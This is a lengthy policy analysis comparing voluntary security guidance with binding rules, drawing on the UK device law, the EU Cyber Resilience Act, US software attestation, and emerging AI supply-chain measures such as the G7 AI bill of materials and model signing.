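Supporters of non-binding advice can fairly claim that it suits a field where nobody yet knows what works. If a guide recommends a test for poisoned training data and researchers show a month later how to defeat it, companies can drop the test immediately. If a statute required the test, they would have to keep paying for it, perhaps with money they could have spent on a better defence. They might also stop looking for a better defence, because they would already count as safe under the law.

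A voluntary process may also bring out facts that companies would withhold from a regulator. An engineer whose company can't trace a third of its training data has good reason not to tell officials who could fine her employer, but in a meeting about best practice she can ask how others solved the problem. The resulting advice can draw on such failures before anyone has worked out what a sensible rule would be.

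There is some evidence for this. The American oil and gas industry stopped sharing its cyber findings when it lost the protected channel CIPAC had provided. But in the facial-recognition talks, companies wouldn't discuss unreleased products even though the result was voluntary, because they feared their competitors as well as the government. Lawmakers can also reduce the fear of regulators. The Cyber Resilience Act protects trade secrets, and reporting a flaw under it doesn't in itself increase a company's liability.

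### The case for rules

A binding standard applies even to companies that would never take part in a voluntary process. Two years after NTIA's participants published a free template for vulnerability disclosure policies, most makers of connected consumer devices still hadn't published a policy. Another template would have done little to help. The companies that ignore advice may well be the ones that most need it, and their customers often can't tell them apart from more careful competitors.

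A rule also protects careful companies, because their rivals can no longer undercut them by skipping the work. Officials can check compliance and publish what they find, so the public doesn't have to rely on a company's own account. A company can quietly stop following advice when profits fall or the executive who cared about it leaves, but it can't drop a legal duty so easily.

These advantages depend on having enough inspectors and someone the law applies to. The Cyber Resilience Act largely exempts open-source developers who don't make money from their software, and foundations that support such software have lighter duties and face no fines. A company that builds the software into a paid product is responsible for checking it. Because of the exemption, even a strict law won't directly cover many of the people in an AI supply chain.

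### How long each takes

If advice is quicker, it should show in the dates:

| Text | Start | Finished | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTIA app privacy code | July 2012 | July 2013 | 12 months |
| NIST Cybersecurity Framework | February 2013 | February 2014 | 12 months |
| NTIA facial-recognition recommendations | February 2014 | June 2016 | 28 months |
| First NTIA documents on SBOMs | July 2018 | Autumn 2019 | About 16 months |
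| EU code for general-purpose AI | September 2024 | July 2025 | Just over 9 months |
| Cyber Resilience Act | September 2022 | October 2024 | 25 months |
| First standard under that act | February 2025 | November 2026 | 21 months |

Voluntary guidance is usually faster to produce than law, but not by as much as its supporters suggest. NTIA's participants took longer to agree on a few voluntary recommendations on facial recognition than the EU took to pass a law covering most connected products. The comparison slightly favors the law, because it counts from the Commission's formal proposal and leaves out the preparation. Most of the political work was finished well before the law was adopted, since Parliament had voted on the text by 12 March 2024, according to the Council of the EU's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024).

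The gap is wider when measured to the date companies have to comply. The Cyber Resilience Act won't fully apply until more than five years after it was proposed, and its supporting standards are arriving close to that deadline. The first was published on 18 November 2026, with over 30 in development, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. That standard sets out general principles, and the standards for particular products come later. A standard creates a presumption of conformity only after the EU's Official Journal cites it.

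Many product standards were due by 30 October 2026, but the comment period for some of ETSI's 17 drafts ran into November. Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA* (2026) expected final versions by December. The standards on the act's basic security requirements aren't due until 30 October 2027, according to Lupa.cz's *CRA se blíží. Připraveni na něj nejsme* (2026), which would leave manufacturers six weeks to redesign, test and document their products. The Lupa.cz article's author was promoting a conference where he would speak on the subject, but the dates support his complaint.

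Legal deadlines can also move. Bitkom, the German digital industry's main association, wants a new two-year transition if the Official Journal hasn't cited the key standards by 11 December 2026. The EU made a similar concession on AI in July 2026, when it postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, partly because the standards weren't ready.

Companies can follow a best practice as soon as it is published, but it sets no deadline for them to do so. If the Cyber Resilience Act keeps to its timetable, its requirement that every manufacturer it covers have a disclosure policy will take effect eleven years after NTIA's participants published their template. That is slow for a law, but the template alone might never have led all those manufacturers to adopt a policy.

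Advice is also easier to revise than a statute, but it can go out of date if nobody revises it. CISA took eleven months to turn its draft SBOM revision into a final text, but the list it replaced was five years old by then. The Commission has until December 2030 to produce its first full review of the Cyber Resilience Act, and any amendment would come after that.

### How precise each is

The advice on SBOMs is far more precise than the law. CISA's 2026 list has 17 data fields and calls for every component at every layer, while the EU's law names no fields and requires only the top layer, which was also all that NTIA's 2021 list required. The Commission can specify the format and contents of SBOMs in a later legal act, and a standard could also go further. But a draft standard on handling flaws concentrates on the top layer, according to the summary in iTeh Standards' *Cybersecurity requirements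 for products with digital elements*. DIN's *Cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements* (2026) lists that draft as open for comment in Germany until 7 October 2026, so the wording may have changed since.

On security updates, the binding standard is more specific than the best practice. NTIA's participants wouldn't say how long a manufacturer should support a device. The Cyber Resilience Act sets a minimum of five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. Its reporting deadlines are just as specific. An official can check a number of years or hours without understanding the product, and a company that dislikes the number can't hold up the text by withholding its consent.

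Voluntary texts therefore tend to be more precise about technical details that companies can agree on, while laws tend to be more precise about how long a company must keep spending money or how soon it must disclose a problem. The AI code falls in between. It lists security measures in some detail, but beyond a minimum each company decides which attackers to guard against. Two signatories could choose very different levels of protection, and the Commission would have to judge whether each was adequate.

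## What changed when voluntary security advice became mandatory, or stopped being so?

In a few fields, governments have made voluntary security advice mandatory, or have dropped a requirement and made compliance voluntary again. Comparing what companies did before and after gives a rough idea of how much the legal requirement mattered, although something else usually changed at the same time. The best evidence comes from connected consumer devices in Britain, because a security consultancy has counted every year since 2018 how many device makers follow one recommendation.

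### Britain's device code becomes law

In 2018 the British government published a voluntary code of practice with 13 guidelines for makers of products such as smart doorbells, speakers and baby monitors. According to *Cyber security of consumer IoT* (2024), a study for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), officials drew it up from existing recommendations with help from the National Cyber Security Centre and outside experts. The European standards body ETSI turned the code into a technical specification in February 2019 and a full European standard, EN 303 645, in June 2020, both of which were also voluntary.

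Only 1.8% of makers had publicly committed to following the code, according to DCMS's *Regulation of consumer connectable product cyber security* (2021), the government's estimate of the costs and benefits of legislating. This probably understates the code's use, since some makers may have followed parts of it without announcing it. The UK Government's *Government response to the Regulatory proposals for consumer Internet of Things (IoT)* nevertheless said that "decisive action is needed".

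Officials also considered a voluntary security label. They assumed that only makers who already met the requirements would use it, and estimated its net benefit at £3.7 million over ten years, compared with £6.8 billion for a law. For both estimates, they assumed that meeting the requirements halves the risk of cybercrime, so the gap mostly reflects how many makers they expected to take part.

Parliament passed the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act in 2022, and its security duties took effect on 29 April 2024. They cover three of the code's 13 guidelines:

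- passwords must be unique to each device or chosen by the user, and hard to guess;
- the maker must publish a contact for reporting security flaws, and say when people who report one will get an acknowledgement and updates;
- the maker must publish the minimum period for which it will provide security updates.

The maker can choose how long that period is. Britain therefore required roughly what NTIA's participants had recommended in 2017, and left out the same expensive part. Makers certify their own products, without outside testing. InterTradeIreland's *Understanding the UK Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act* explains that products that meet the ETSI standard are presumed to comply. The maximum fine is £10 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, plus up to £20,000 a day if the breach continues.

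### Eight years of counting

The yearly count covers the duty to publish a contact for reporting security flaws. The consultancy, Copper Horse, works with the IoT Security Foundation, whose 2018 figure, the first in the series, showed that fewer than one maker in ten published a contact. Copper Horse's researchers list the makers of the best-selling connected products at popular retailers around the world, then look on each maker's website for a way to report a flaw. The check is simple, and Copper Horse publishes the data so that others can repeat it.

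| Year | Makers with a public way to report flaws | What else happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 9.7% | Britain published its code |
| 2019 | 13.3% | The government consulted on a law |
| 2020 | 18.9% | ETSI published EN 303 645 |
| 2021 | 21.6% | The government introduced its bill |
| 2022 | 27.1% | Parliament passed the act |
| 2023 | 24.0% | The sample grew from 332 makers to 446 |
| 2024 | 35.6% | The duties took effect |
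| 2025 | 40.5% | Second count under the law |

The latest edition of *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Usage in Global Consumer IoT* (Panesar, Neve and colleagues, 2026) gives the 2025 figure as 199 of 491 makers. At first sight, the law made no difference, since the share rose by about 4.4 percentage points a year from 2018 to 2022 and about 4.5 from 2022 to 2025. In 2022 the researchers had extended the existing trend and projected just under 40% for 2025.

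That comparison is biased against the law, because the net addition of 114 makers in 2023 pulled the average down. *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy (VDP) Usage in Global Consumer IoT* (Neve and Rogers, 2024) reports that, within the larger sample, the share rose by 11.6 points in the year the duties took effect, the biggest annual rise in the series. The earlier trend also doesn't show what would have happened without a law, because makers had known since May 2019 that one might be coming, and some presumably prepared for it.

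The timescales in makers' policies are better evidence that the law had an effect. British law requires makers to say when they will respond to a report, which a company that only wanted to hear about flaws might not bother to do. In 2023, 42 of the 107 makers with a policy gave some timescale (39%). This rose to 97 of 163 (60%) in 2024 and 136 of 199 (68%) in 2025. Of the 24 makers already in the sample that adopted a policy between the 2024 and 2025 counts, 20 included timescales from the start. Some of the new policies mention the British act by name, and others are in the legal section of the maker's website, where a researcher is unlikely to look. The law explains this pattern much better than a general improvement in the industry's habits would.

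The researchers also checked the makers of popular products at a handful of large shops in three markets:

| Shops in | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 56% | 73% | 86% |
| European Union | 57% | 61% | 77% |
| United States | 38% | 45% | 78% |

British and EU shops started at the same level. In the year the duties took effect, the British figure rose by 17 points, the EU figure by five and the American figure by seven. That looks like an effect of the law, though each figure covers only 41 to 75 entries. The 2025 figures are harder to compare with earlier ones because the researchers began counting at most 15 makers per shop. This cut Walmart's list from 29 makers to 15, which probably removed many obscure brands and made the American result look better. British law may also explain some of the rise outside Britain, since makers normally publish a policy written for British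 customers on a website that anyone can read.

The act also binds retailers, which gives shops a reason to press their suppliers to comply. By 2025 every popular maker the researchers checked at Currys, John Lewis and Argos had a policy. On Amazon's British site only nine of 15 did, the lowest share of any shop tested. An ordinary retailer can drop a supplier that won't comply, but a marketplace lists products from many outside sellers, some of whom disappear within months. On Walmart's site the researchers found a vehicle tracker with no brand name, so there was no way to tell whose policy to look for.

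Makers changed their behaviour without seeing anyone fined. The Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS), which enforces the device law, says in its *Delivery Report 2025/26* that it assessed over 100 products and checked more than 200 disclosure policies that year while "building evidence for future enforcement". Its list of enforcement actions from October 2025 to March 2026 covers other products but includes nothing under the device law. The prospect of a fine seems to have been enough for many established brands. It has had less effect on newcomers, since only 16 of the 68 makers added in 2025 had a disclosure policy. Some of those without one may not sell in Britain, in which case they are not breaking British law.

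There is no such series for passwords and update periods. DSIT's researchers surveyed makers between November 2023 and April 2024, just before the duties began. They tried to reach 394 makers, of which 33 took part. Some refused because they feared admitting that they didn't comply. Of the 33, 17 said that all their products met the password rule and nine said the same of the update rule. Those who answered probably also overstated their compliance. Nineteen of the 33 said they published a contact for all products, but when the researchers checked 70 companies' public information, they found evidence of this for only 24.

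Makers of business devices complicate the case for legislation, because Copper Horse found that 44 out of 48 had a disclosure policy even though the British act covers only consumer products. Their large customers may well insist on one. But the 48 are a fixed group and may be better than average, since the British government found low awareness and uptake of the security principles it published for business devices in 2022, according to ISMS.online's *The Government Is Consulting on an Enterprise IoT Security Law*. The government also cites a 2021 figure that 58% of British businesses made no security or procurement checks when buying connected devices. It has since consulted on legislation for business devices too.

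### The American label

The United States chose a voluntary label, an option Britain had rejected. In March 2024, a month before Britain's duties took effect, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecoms regulator, created the Cyber Trust Mark for wireless consumer devices. To get the mark, a manufacturer has an approved laboratory test its product, then applies to one of several private label administrators. A lead administrator coordinates them and helps the FCC settle the program's details.

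The programme soon stalled. The FCC had conditionally approved 11 label administrators and chosen UL Solutions, a large American testing company, as the lead. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Looking for New Cyber Trust Mark Administrator* (2026) reports that the FCC paused the programme in June 2025 because UL had a joint venture with a Chinese firm and test sites in China. Nextgov/FCW's *UL Solutions withdraws as lead admin for FCC cyber label program* (2026) reports that Anne Neuberger, who had been President Biden's deputy national security adviser for cybersecurity, disputed the investigation into these ties, arguing that the government could simply require UL to test the devices elsewhere. One label administrator withdrew in August 2025, and UL followed in December.

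In January 2026 the FCC invited new applications, and on 13 April it named the ioXt Alliance, an industry certification group, as the new lead. *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Selects ioXt Alliance* (FCC, 2026) still describes the programme as voluntary. According to a press release from the same day (FCC, 2026), the FCC and the alliance would work together to finalise how the programme would run, so the FCC was still preparing to use the label more than two years after creating it.

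Makers never had a proper chance to apply for the American label, so this doesn't show that they would have shunned it. The delay had more to do with the label's design. Britain lets makers certify themselves, so it didn't need to approve laboratories or administrators before it could start. The American scheme is voluntary but stricter, since an outsider has to test each product. It may also become compulsory for some sellers, because an executive order of June 2025 kept a plan to require the label, from January 2027, on consumer devices that companies sell to federal agencies.

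Many of the best-known device makers had set up a channel for reporting security flaws, though no American law required it. Consumer Reports' *Who Ya' Gonna Call?* looked at 75 makers of popular devices and found that 28%, including some lock makers, had no easily discoverable way to report a flaw.

### The form that software suppliers no longer have to sign

President Biden's executive order of May 2021, which led to the minimum elements for SBOMs, also led to a purchasing rule for software. NIST had published a voluntary guide, the Secure Software Development Framework, in 2020. In September 2022 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-22-18, which told agencies to use a supplier's software only if the supplier attested that it followed certain practices from the framework. The first deadlines fell in 2023, but CISA hadn't finished the attestation form.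 OMB then moved the deadlines to June 2024 for critical software and September 2024 for the rest.

Suppose Northside Software, which supplies the hospital's scheduling program, had wanted to sell it to a federal veterans' hospital in 2025. A Northside executive would have signed CISA's form to confirm that the company built its software in a protected environment, kept records of where its components came from as far as feasible, used automated tools to look for flaws before each release, and accepted reports of flaws from outsiders. If Northside couldn't confirm one of these, it could have explained the gap and set out a plan to close it. A deliberate lie on the form could have led to prosecution. But agencies didn't have to verify the answers, and Northside would have needed an outside assessor only if it chose not to confirm its practices itself.

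In January 2025 President Biden ordered officials to write the form into the government's general procurement rules and to have CISA check a sample of the answers. President Trump cancelled that plan in June. Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026) reports that many in the industry took this as a sign that he disliked the whole idea. On 23 January 2026 OMB withdrew the requirement in memorandum M-26-05. The full rule, which covered more than critical software, had applied for about sixteen months.

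The new memorandum is four paragraphs long, according to Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026) explains that an agency may still ask for an attestation based on its own risk assessment, and may still ask for an SBOM. In the passage quoted in Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026), OMB criticises the old rules as "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes". It also complains that they kept agencies from tailoring requirements to their own needs and ignored insecure hardware.

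The forms were "unproven" mostly because the government never set out to learn whether they worked. Agencies collected them directly or through an online repository run by CISA. There seems to be no public total of how many suppliers signed, admitted a gap, or closed one. CISA's sample checks could have shown whether the signed forms were accurate, but the White House cancelled the checks before they began.

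It is also unclear how burdensome the attestation was. In *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, a response from the software industry group SAFECode, Lipner writes that the group didn't find it "especially burdensome". The group objected mainly that the form covered only some of the practices in NIST's framework. Lipner thinks a company with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet the requirements anyway and produce the evidence in the course of its normal work.

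If he is right, the withdrawal will change little at such companies. A supplier that adopted a practice only because a federal customer asked for it has more reason to drop it. Some suppliers will also have other reasons to continue, such as the Cyber Resilience Act. Nobody appears to have published a study of what suppliers did next, so the public evidence consists of statements from lawyers and trade groups.

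When the attestation requirement was rescinded, suppliers lost a common form as well as a duty. Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026) describes a move from a uniform approach to requirements tailored by each agency. A company that sells to ten agencies could in theory receive ten questionnaires. *OMB Rescinds Secure Software Development Mandate in Favor of a Risk-Based Approach* (2026), a law firm's alert, says the old attestation had created uncertainty for contractors, while Morrison Foerster expects more uncertainty without it. Both claims are plausible, since companies spent years preparing for a rule that changed almost as soon as they had met it.

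### Medical devices, pipelines and telephone networks

SBOMs for medical devices were voluntary until a December 2022 statute gave the FDA the power to require one with each application to sell a new device that can connect to the internet. Since October 2023 the agency has been able to refuse applications that lack one. Its guidance refers makers to the definition of an SBOM that NTIA's participants wrote. The statute also required makers to plan how to monitor and fix flaws, so any improvement in security could come from either duty. The statute doesn't apply to the thousands of older devices already in hospitals, and it requires makers to give the SBOM to the FDA rather than to the hospital.

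Pipeline operators went from advice to orders much more suddenly. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which oversees pipeline security as well as airports, had relied on voluntary guidelines since 2011. In 2018 GAO reported that the operators of at least 34 of the 100 pipeline systems TSA considered most critical had told the agency they had no critical facilities, which would have excused them from many of the recommended measures. On 7 May 2021 Colonial Pipeline, which carried nearly half the fuel used on the American East Coast, shut down its pipeline after criminals got in through an old remote-access account that needed only a password and encrypted the company's business computers.

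Three weeks later TSA ordered major operators to report incidents to CISA, appoint a security coordinator and compare their practices with its guidelines. A second order in July required specific protective measures. Operators complained that it was too rigid for their equipment, and a year later TSA rewrote it to focus on results. The orders came with inspections. Company boards also gave security much more attention, though the attack alone might have caused that. TSA kept parts of the second order secret for security reasons, and outsiders have no figures comparable to the British device series.

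In telecoms, the FCC imposed a security requirement and then withdrew it. In late 2024 American officials disclosed that hackers linked to the Chinese government, known as Salt Typhoon, had broken into at least nine telecoms companies. In January 2025, days before the change of president, the FCC ruled that a 1994 wiretapping law required carriers to secure their networks against unlawful access. It also proposed that carriers certify every year that they had a security plan. Under a new chairman, the commission withdrew both the ruling and the proposal in November 2025 by two votes to one. The majority said the FCC had misread the law, and pointed to carriers' commitments to patch equipment faster, tighten access and search harder for intruders. The dissenting commissioner objected that those commitments were unenforceable. The ruling lasted ten months, too short a time to show whether it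 changed anything, and the public has no way to check whether carriers are keeping their commitments.

### Did voluntary texts make the law quicker or better?

| Case | Voluntary text | First legal or purchasing duty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| British consumer devices | Code of practice, 2018 | April 2024 | About 6 years |
| Pipelines | TSA guidelines, 2011 | May 2021 | About 10 years |
| Medical-device SBOMs | NTIA participants' definition, 2019 | 2023 | About 4 years |
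| Federal software | NIST framework, 2020 | June 2024 | About 4 years |

A finished text saves drafting time once a government has decided to act. TSA could issue its first pipeline order within three weeks partly because it could tell operators to measure themselves against guidelines they already had. But those guidelines had been available for ten years before a fuel shortage led TSA to require this. How long voluntary advice takes to become mandatory depends much more on political will than on whether the text is ready.

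It is harder to tell whether the voluntary text delayed the law. Britain consulted on legislation about a year after it published its code, so the code can't have delayed that step for long. Later delays had other causes, including the pandemic, according to the foreword to Neve and Rogers's report. The voluntary period also helped ministers argue for a law, because officials could cite the fact that only 1.8% of makers had committed to the code. Voluntary guidelines may have delayed pipeline regulation, because TSA could point to them for a decade when asked what it was doing, though nobody knows whether it would otherwise have regulated sooner. In telecoms, the FCC cited companies' promises as a reason to remove a legal duty.

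There is better evidence that a voluntary text improves the law that follows. British makers told DSIT's researchers that the security requirements were generally straightforward, apart from stating an update period, and industry representatives liked how the government had phased in a few requirements from a familiar code. They mostly complained about matters that the code had not needed to cover. They were unsure which products the act covered and what to write in the statement of compliance, and they worried about having to scrap unsold stock. By contrast, TSA's second pipeline order went well beyond its guidelines, and TSA had to rewrite it.

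However, legislators may adopt only the parts that companies already find easy. Britain made three of 13 guidelines compulsory, and a manufacturer can meet the one on updates by stating that it will provide them for only a short period. People drafting mandatory rules can also overlook good voluntary work. Panesar and colleagues criticise a draft European standard for the Cyber Resilience Act that would let a manufacturer use its ordinary customer-service address to receive reports of flaws, which they say has "historically been disastrous for security researchers". They see no sign that such researchers contributed to the draft, even though an international standard on the subject already existed.

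### What the compliance figures leave out

A disclosure policy is useful only if someone reads the reports and fixes the flaws. Panesar and colleagues looked at figures published by HackerOne, a company that handles such reports for others, and found that the exercise-bike maker Peloton met HackerOne's recommended response times for only 11% of reports. Weber, a barbecue maker that seems to have adopted its policy because of legislation, met them for 33%. Some of the slow cases may have involved hardware faults that take months to repair. Other companies had not kept their policies up to date. Tefal's product manuals linked to a policy page that no longer existed, and a contact file published by Life360, which makes tracking tags, had expired almost three years earlier.

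A bad response to a vulnerability report can do more harm than no response. In 2018 a researcher found that an app for checking bin collections in York exposed other users' personal data, and reported it through the city council's official channel. The council announced a data breach and reported the researcher to the police, who concluded there was no offence. A count of disclosure policies would have missed this failure, because the council had an official channel.

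The series also gives every maker equal weight, so a company that sells ten million cameras counts the same as one that sells a few hundred. The 40.5% could therefore correspond to a much larger share of the devices people buy. The results from the large shops suggest this, and the researchers think the remaining problem may lie mainly with little-known brands that sell less. Insecure devices from small brands can still do damage, though, because attackers building a network of hijacked devices don't care who made them.

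None of the figures measures whether criminals now hijack fewer British devices. A researcher could compare the number of infected devices on home networks in Britain and in similar countries before and after April 2024. This would probably understate the act's effect, because makers sell much the same products everywhere and people keep old cameras for years, but it would measure progress towards the act's purpose more directly than counting web pages does.

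## What has been produced for AI supply chains so far?

Neither Senate bill has become law, but government agencies and companies have already written much of what a CISA process would cover. Since the start of 2025 they have published an ingredient list for AI systems, guidance for buyers and developers, a British code that became a European standard, and a method for signing models. All of these are voluntary, and most come from agencies working with each other or companies working with each other. People who label data or maintain open datasets probably had little say.

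### The G7's ingredient list

An SBOM for AI, sometimes called an AIBOM, extends the software ingredient list to models and datasets. The cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries, including CISA, published *SBOM for AI: Minimum Elements* with the European Commission on 12 May 2026. They had released an outline in June 2025, *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (BSI, 2025). Germany's BSI led the work with its Italian counterpart. According to the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), the agencies' experts then met from August 2025 to February 2026 and agreed on the 2026 text by consensus.

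The list has 50 elements in seven groups, which the agencies call clusters:

| Cluster | Elements | What a supplier records |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Who made the list, when, and with which tool |
| System | 9 | The parts of the AI system, its producer, and how data moves through it |
| Models | 13 | Each model's name, version, hash, licence and training methods |
| Datasets | 10 | Each dataset's origin, contents, sensitivity and licence |
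| Infrastructure | 2 | The software needed to run the system, and a link to a hardware list |
| Security | 4 | Protective measures, certificates, a security contact and known flaws |
| Performance | 2 | Results of security tests, and figures such as uptime |

These come on top of the minimum elements for ordinary software. Some are exact, such as a model's hash, but others are very loose. Under "security controls", a supplier could list encryption, locked doors, staff procedures or a link to a guideline, and no two suppliers are likely to give the same answer.

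The agencies also considered an element describing how independently an AI system can act, which would help a buyer judge how much damage someone could do by taking control of it. They left it out, partly because different countries might deal with it through safety rules. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group acknowledges that the list improves security only if buyers connect it to tools such as vulnerability scanners and security alerts.

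Friedman and Leiserson (2026) give the most detailed criticism in *Driving AI Transparency*, a memo for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology. Allan Friedman ran NTIA's talks on SBOMs. They object that a list its own publishers call "not mandatory" can't serve as a minimum, that some of the elements are too open-ended to fill in consistently, and that the agencies wrote it without wide participation.

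The first complaint is weak, because NTIA's 2021 list didn't oblige anyone to produce an SBOM either. The second is much stronger, since a computer can't compare entries that every supplier writes differently. On the third, Friedman naturally favours the kind of process he used to run, but it would have helped the agencies to hear from model developers and repository staff, before publication, which elements they could fill in.

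No one seems to have counted how many suppliers use the G7 list. SPDX and CycloneDX, the two main SBOM formats, can already describe models and datasets, so suppliers don't have to wait for a new format. Friedman and Leiserson report that several companies sell AIBOM tools and that more than one major contractor claims to keep AIBOMs internally, possibly in anticipation of government requirements. This is the account of two well-connected people, and it doesn't show how common the practice is.

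### Filling in the list for one model

Suppose Northside Software, the imaginary supplier of the hospital's scheduling program, wants to sell a model that summarises doctors' notes. It downloads an open base model, Base-8, and fine-tunes it (trains it further on a smaller set of examples). Each example pairs a note licensed from a hospital group with a summary written by a contractor's staff. A hospital asks Northside for an SBOM for AI.

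| Element | What Northside can enter | How hard it is |
|---|---|---|
| Model name, version and producer | Note Summary 1.0, by Northside | Easy |
| Model hash | A fingerprint computed from its own weights file | Easy |
| Model licence | Its own terms, and the licence on Base-8's download page | Easy to copy, but the page may be wrong |
| Infrastructure software | PyTorch and other libraries, as listed by a tool | Easy to produce, harder to get right |
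| Model description, including lineage | "Fine-tuned from Base-8" | Easy for one step back, often impossible beyond it |
| Provenance of the doctors' notes | The hospital group, the dates and the cleaning steps | Known, but the contract may forbid naming the group |
| Provenance of the summaries | "Written by a contractor" | Northside may not know who wrote them, or where |
| Provenance of Base-8's training data | Whatever Base-8's developer has published | Often unknown to Northside and a trade secret for the developer |
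| Hash of Base-8's training data | Nothing, unless the developer published one | Impossible without the files |
| Security controls | As much or as little as it likes | Northside may fear helping attackers, or making a promise it could break |

The two entries about Northside's own model are easy to fill in because Northside has the file. Entries get harder with each step back along the supply chain. Friedman and Leiserson divide possible fields similarly. They think names, versions, suppliers and licences are ready for general use, while a dataset's original sources, country of origin and processing history need more work. Even a dataset's hash can be difficult to provide if the dataset is very large or is a shared folder that people keep editing.

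The list has no dedicated field for the labelling contractor. The G7 agencies want suppliers to record labelling steps and tools, but not who did the labelling. The 21 fields that Friedman and Leiserson suggest for a future list don't include the labeller either. Northside could mention the contractor under provenance, but nothing on the list prompts it to.

The finished list could help the hospital a lot in one emergency and hardly at all in another. Suppose Base-8's developer announces that an intruder replaced the model's file on a public repository for two days. The hospital searches its lists for Base-8 and finds that Northside's product uses it. The hash of Northside's own model can't show whether the product was built on the replaced file, because fine-tuning changes the weights and therefore the hash. But if Northside also recorded the hash of the Base-8 file it downloaded, Northside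 can tell within minutes whether it got the intruder's version.

Suppose researchers discover that someone planted harmful text in a large open dataset. The hospital searches for the dataset and finds nothing, because neither it nor Northside knows what went into Base-8. Northside can ask the developer, who may not reply. If the entry is blank, the hospital can't tell whether Northside doesn't know or won't say. CISA's 2026 list for ordinary software has separate labels for those two cases, and Friedman and Leiserson also want an AIBOM to document such gaps explicitly.

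### Advice on what to do with models and data

In October 2025 the Australian Signals Directorate (2025), Australia's cyber intelligence agency, published guidance on AI supply chains with agencies from seven other countries, including the NSA but not CISA. The guidance covers data, models, software, hardware and outside services, and includes questions buyers can ask vendors, such as how they check that a saved model is not compromised. The agencies recommend requiring an AIBOM, keeping outside data on an isolated system until it passes tests, and maintaining a register of approved model versions. But they leave each organisation to decide which measures come first.

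Earlier that year, in May, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, with agencies from Australia, New Zealand and Britain, had published advice on AI data security. It recommends tracking where data came from, checking that no one has altered it, and using digital signatures to confirm who made each revision.

The British government went further towards a formal standard. In January 2025 it published a voluntary 13-principle code of practice for the cyber security of AI, after a consultation in which 80% of respondents supported its plan. ETSI turned the code into a technical specification that April and into a full European standard, EN 304 223, about a year after the code appeared. Britain's device code also became a European standard, though more slowly, and unlike the AI code it is backed by law.

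Under the code, developers should publish hashes of the model components they release. If they train on public data, they should record where they got it, including the web address and the date. A company that uses a poorly documented model has to justify the choice in writing and assess the risk. This lets developers keep secrets but creates extra paperwork for their customers. No one appears to be counting how many companies follow the code, although counting developers that publish hashes would be about as simple as counting device makers that publish a security contact.

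NIST published a preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile in December 2025. The draft applies the outcomes in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to protecting AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. Supply chains are one part of the draft. As with the framework, each organisation chooses how much to do.

The companies' own document, the Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), is more demanding. The coalition is an industry group whose founders include Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Its document describes about three dozen threats and matches each with countermeasures. One threat is that someone secretly changes the mix of training data, which might be 80% text from the developer's best sources, 15% news and 5% forums. This could bias the model without changing any of the text itself, so the coalition wants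 developers to keep a tamper-proof record of the proportions. It also recommends that two people review any change to the code that defines a model.

Companies usually resist such costly controls in voluntary texts. But the Coalition for Secure AI did not ask its members to promise to follow the paper, and no one checks whether they do, so they gave up little by agreeing to it. The approved version still has a placeholder where a link to further material should be.

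### Signing a model

A signature lets a user check who released a model and whether anyone has changed it since. The developer computes a hash for every file in the model, puts the hashes in a list, and signs the list with a secret key. The user recomputes the hashes and checks the signature with the developer's public key. If anyone has changed a single weight, the hashes won't match those in the signed list.

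In April 2025, OpenSSF, the open-source security foundation, released the first stable version of a tool for signing AI models, developed with Google, Nvidia and others. Nvidia signs the models in its own catalogue. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends checking signatures after training, before deployment and while the model is running.

A signature can't show that a model was safe when the developer signed it. The Australian Signals Directorate likewise says that such checks on data don't reveal changes made before publication. If Base-8's developer unknowingly trained it on poisoned text, the signature would still be valid.

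### What developers do in practice

Most of the evidence on actual practice comes from Hugging Face, the largest public repository of AI models. This evidence provides little information about models that companies sell privately, a weakness it shares with SBOM studies based on public code.

Documentation is patchy, though better for the most used models. Liang and colleagues (2024) analysed 32,111 model cards, the pages on which developers describe their models, from Hugging Face. Fewer than half the models on the site had a card, but those models accounted for about 90% of downloads. Developers filled in the training section most often and neglected the sections on limitations and evaluation. The data came from 2022, so practice may have changed.

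*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, a larger 2025 study by Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, traced family relationships among 1.86 million models. As developers adapted one another's models, the model cards tended to get shorter and to rely more on templates and automatically generated text. The licences also changed, often in ways that broke the original model's terms. Information is therefore lost at the steps an SBOM for AI is supposed to record.

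Even the licence, one of the easy fields in Northside's list, is often unreliable. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, also from 2025, Jewitt and colleagues followed licences through 364,000 datasets, 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects. When a model went into an application, the developer dropped restrictions in 35.5% of cases by choosing a more permissive licence. Checking a licence against every earlier model and dataset could take a lawyer days, rather than the few seconds needed to copy it from a download page.

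Many developers save models with pickle, a Python format that can contain instructions as well as data, so opening a pickle file can run an attacker's code. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends safer formats that store only data, and says they rarely have significant downsides. Yet Kellas and colleagues found in their 2025 paper *PickleBall* that 44.9% of popular models on Hugging Face still used pickle. Users can tell the software to load only the weights, but 15% of these models wouldn't load that way. A busy engineer who encounters one will be tempted to turn the protection off.

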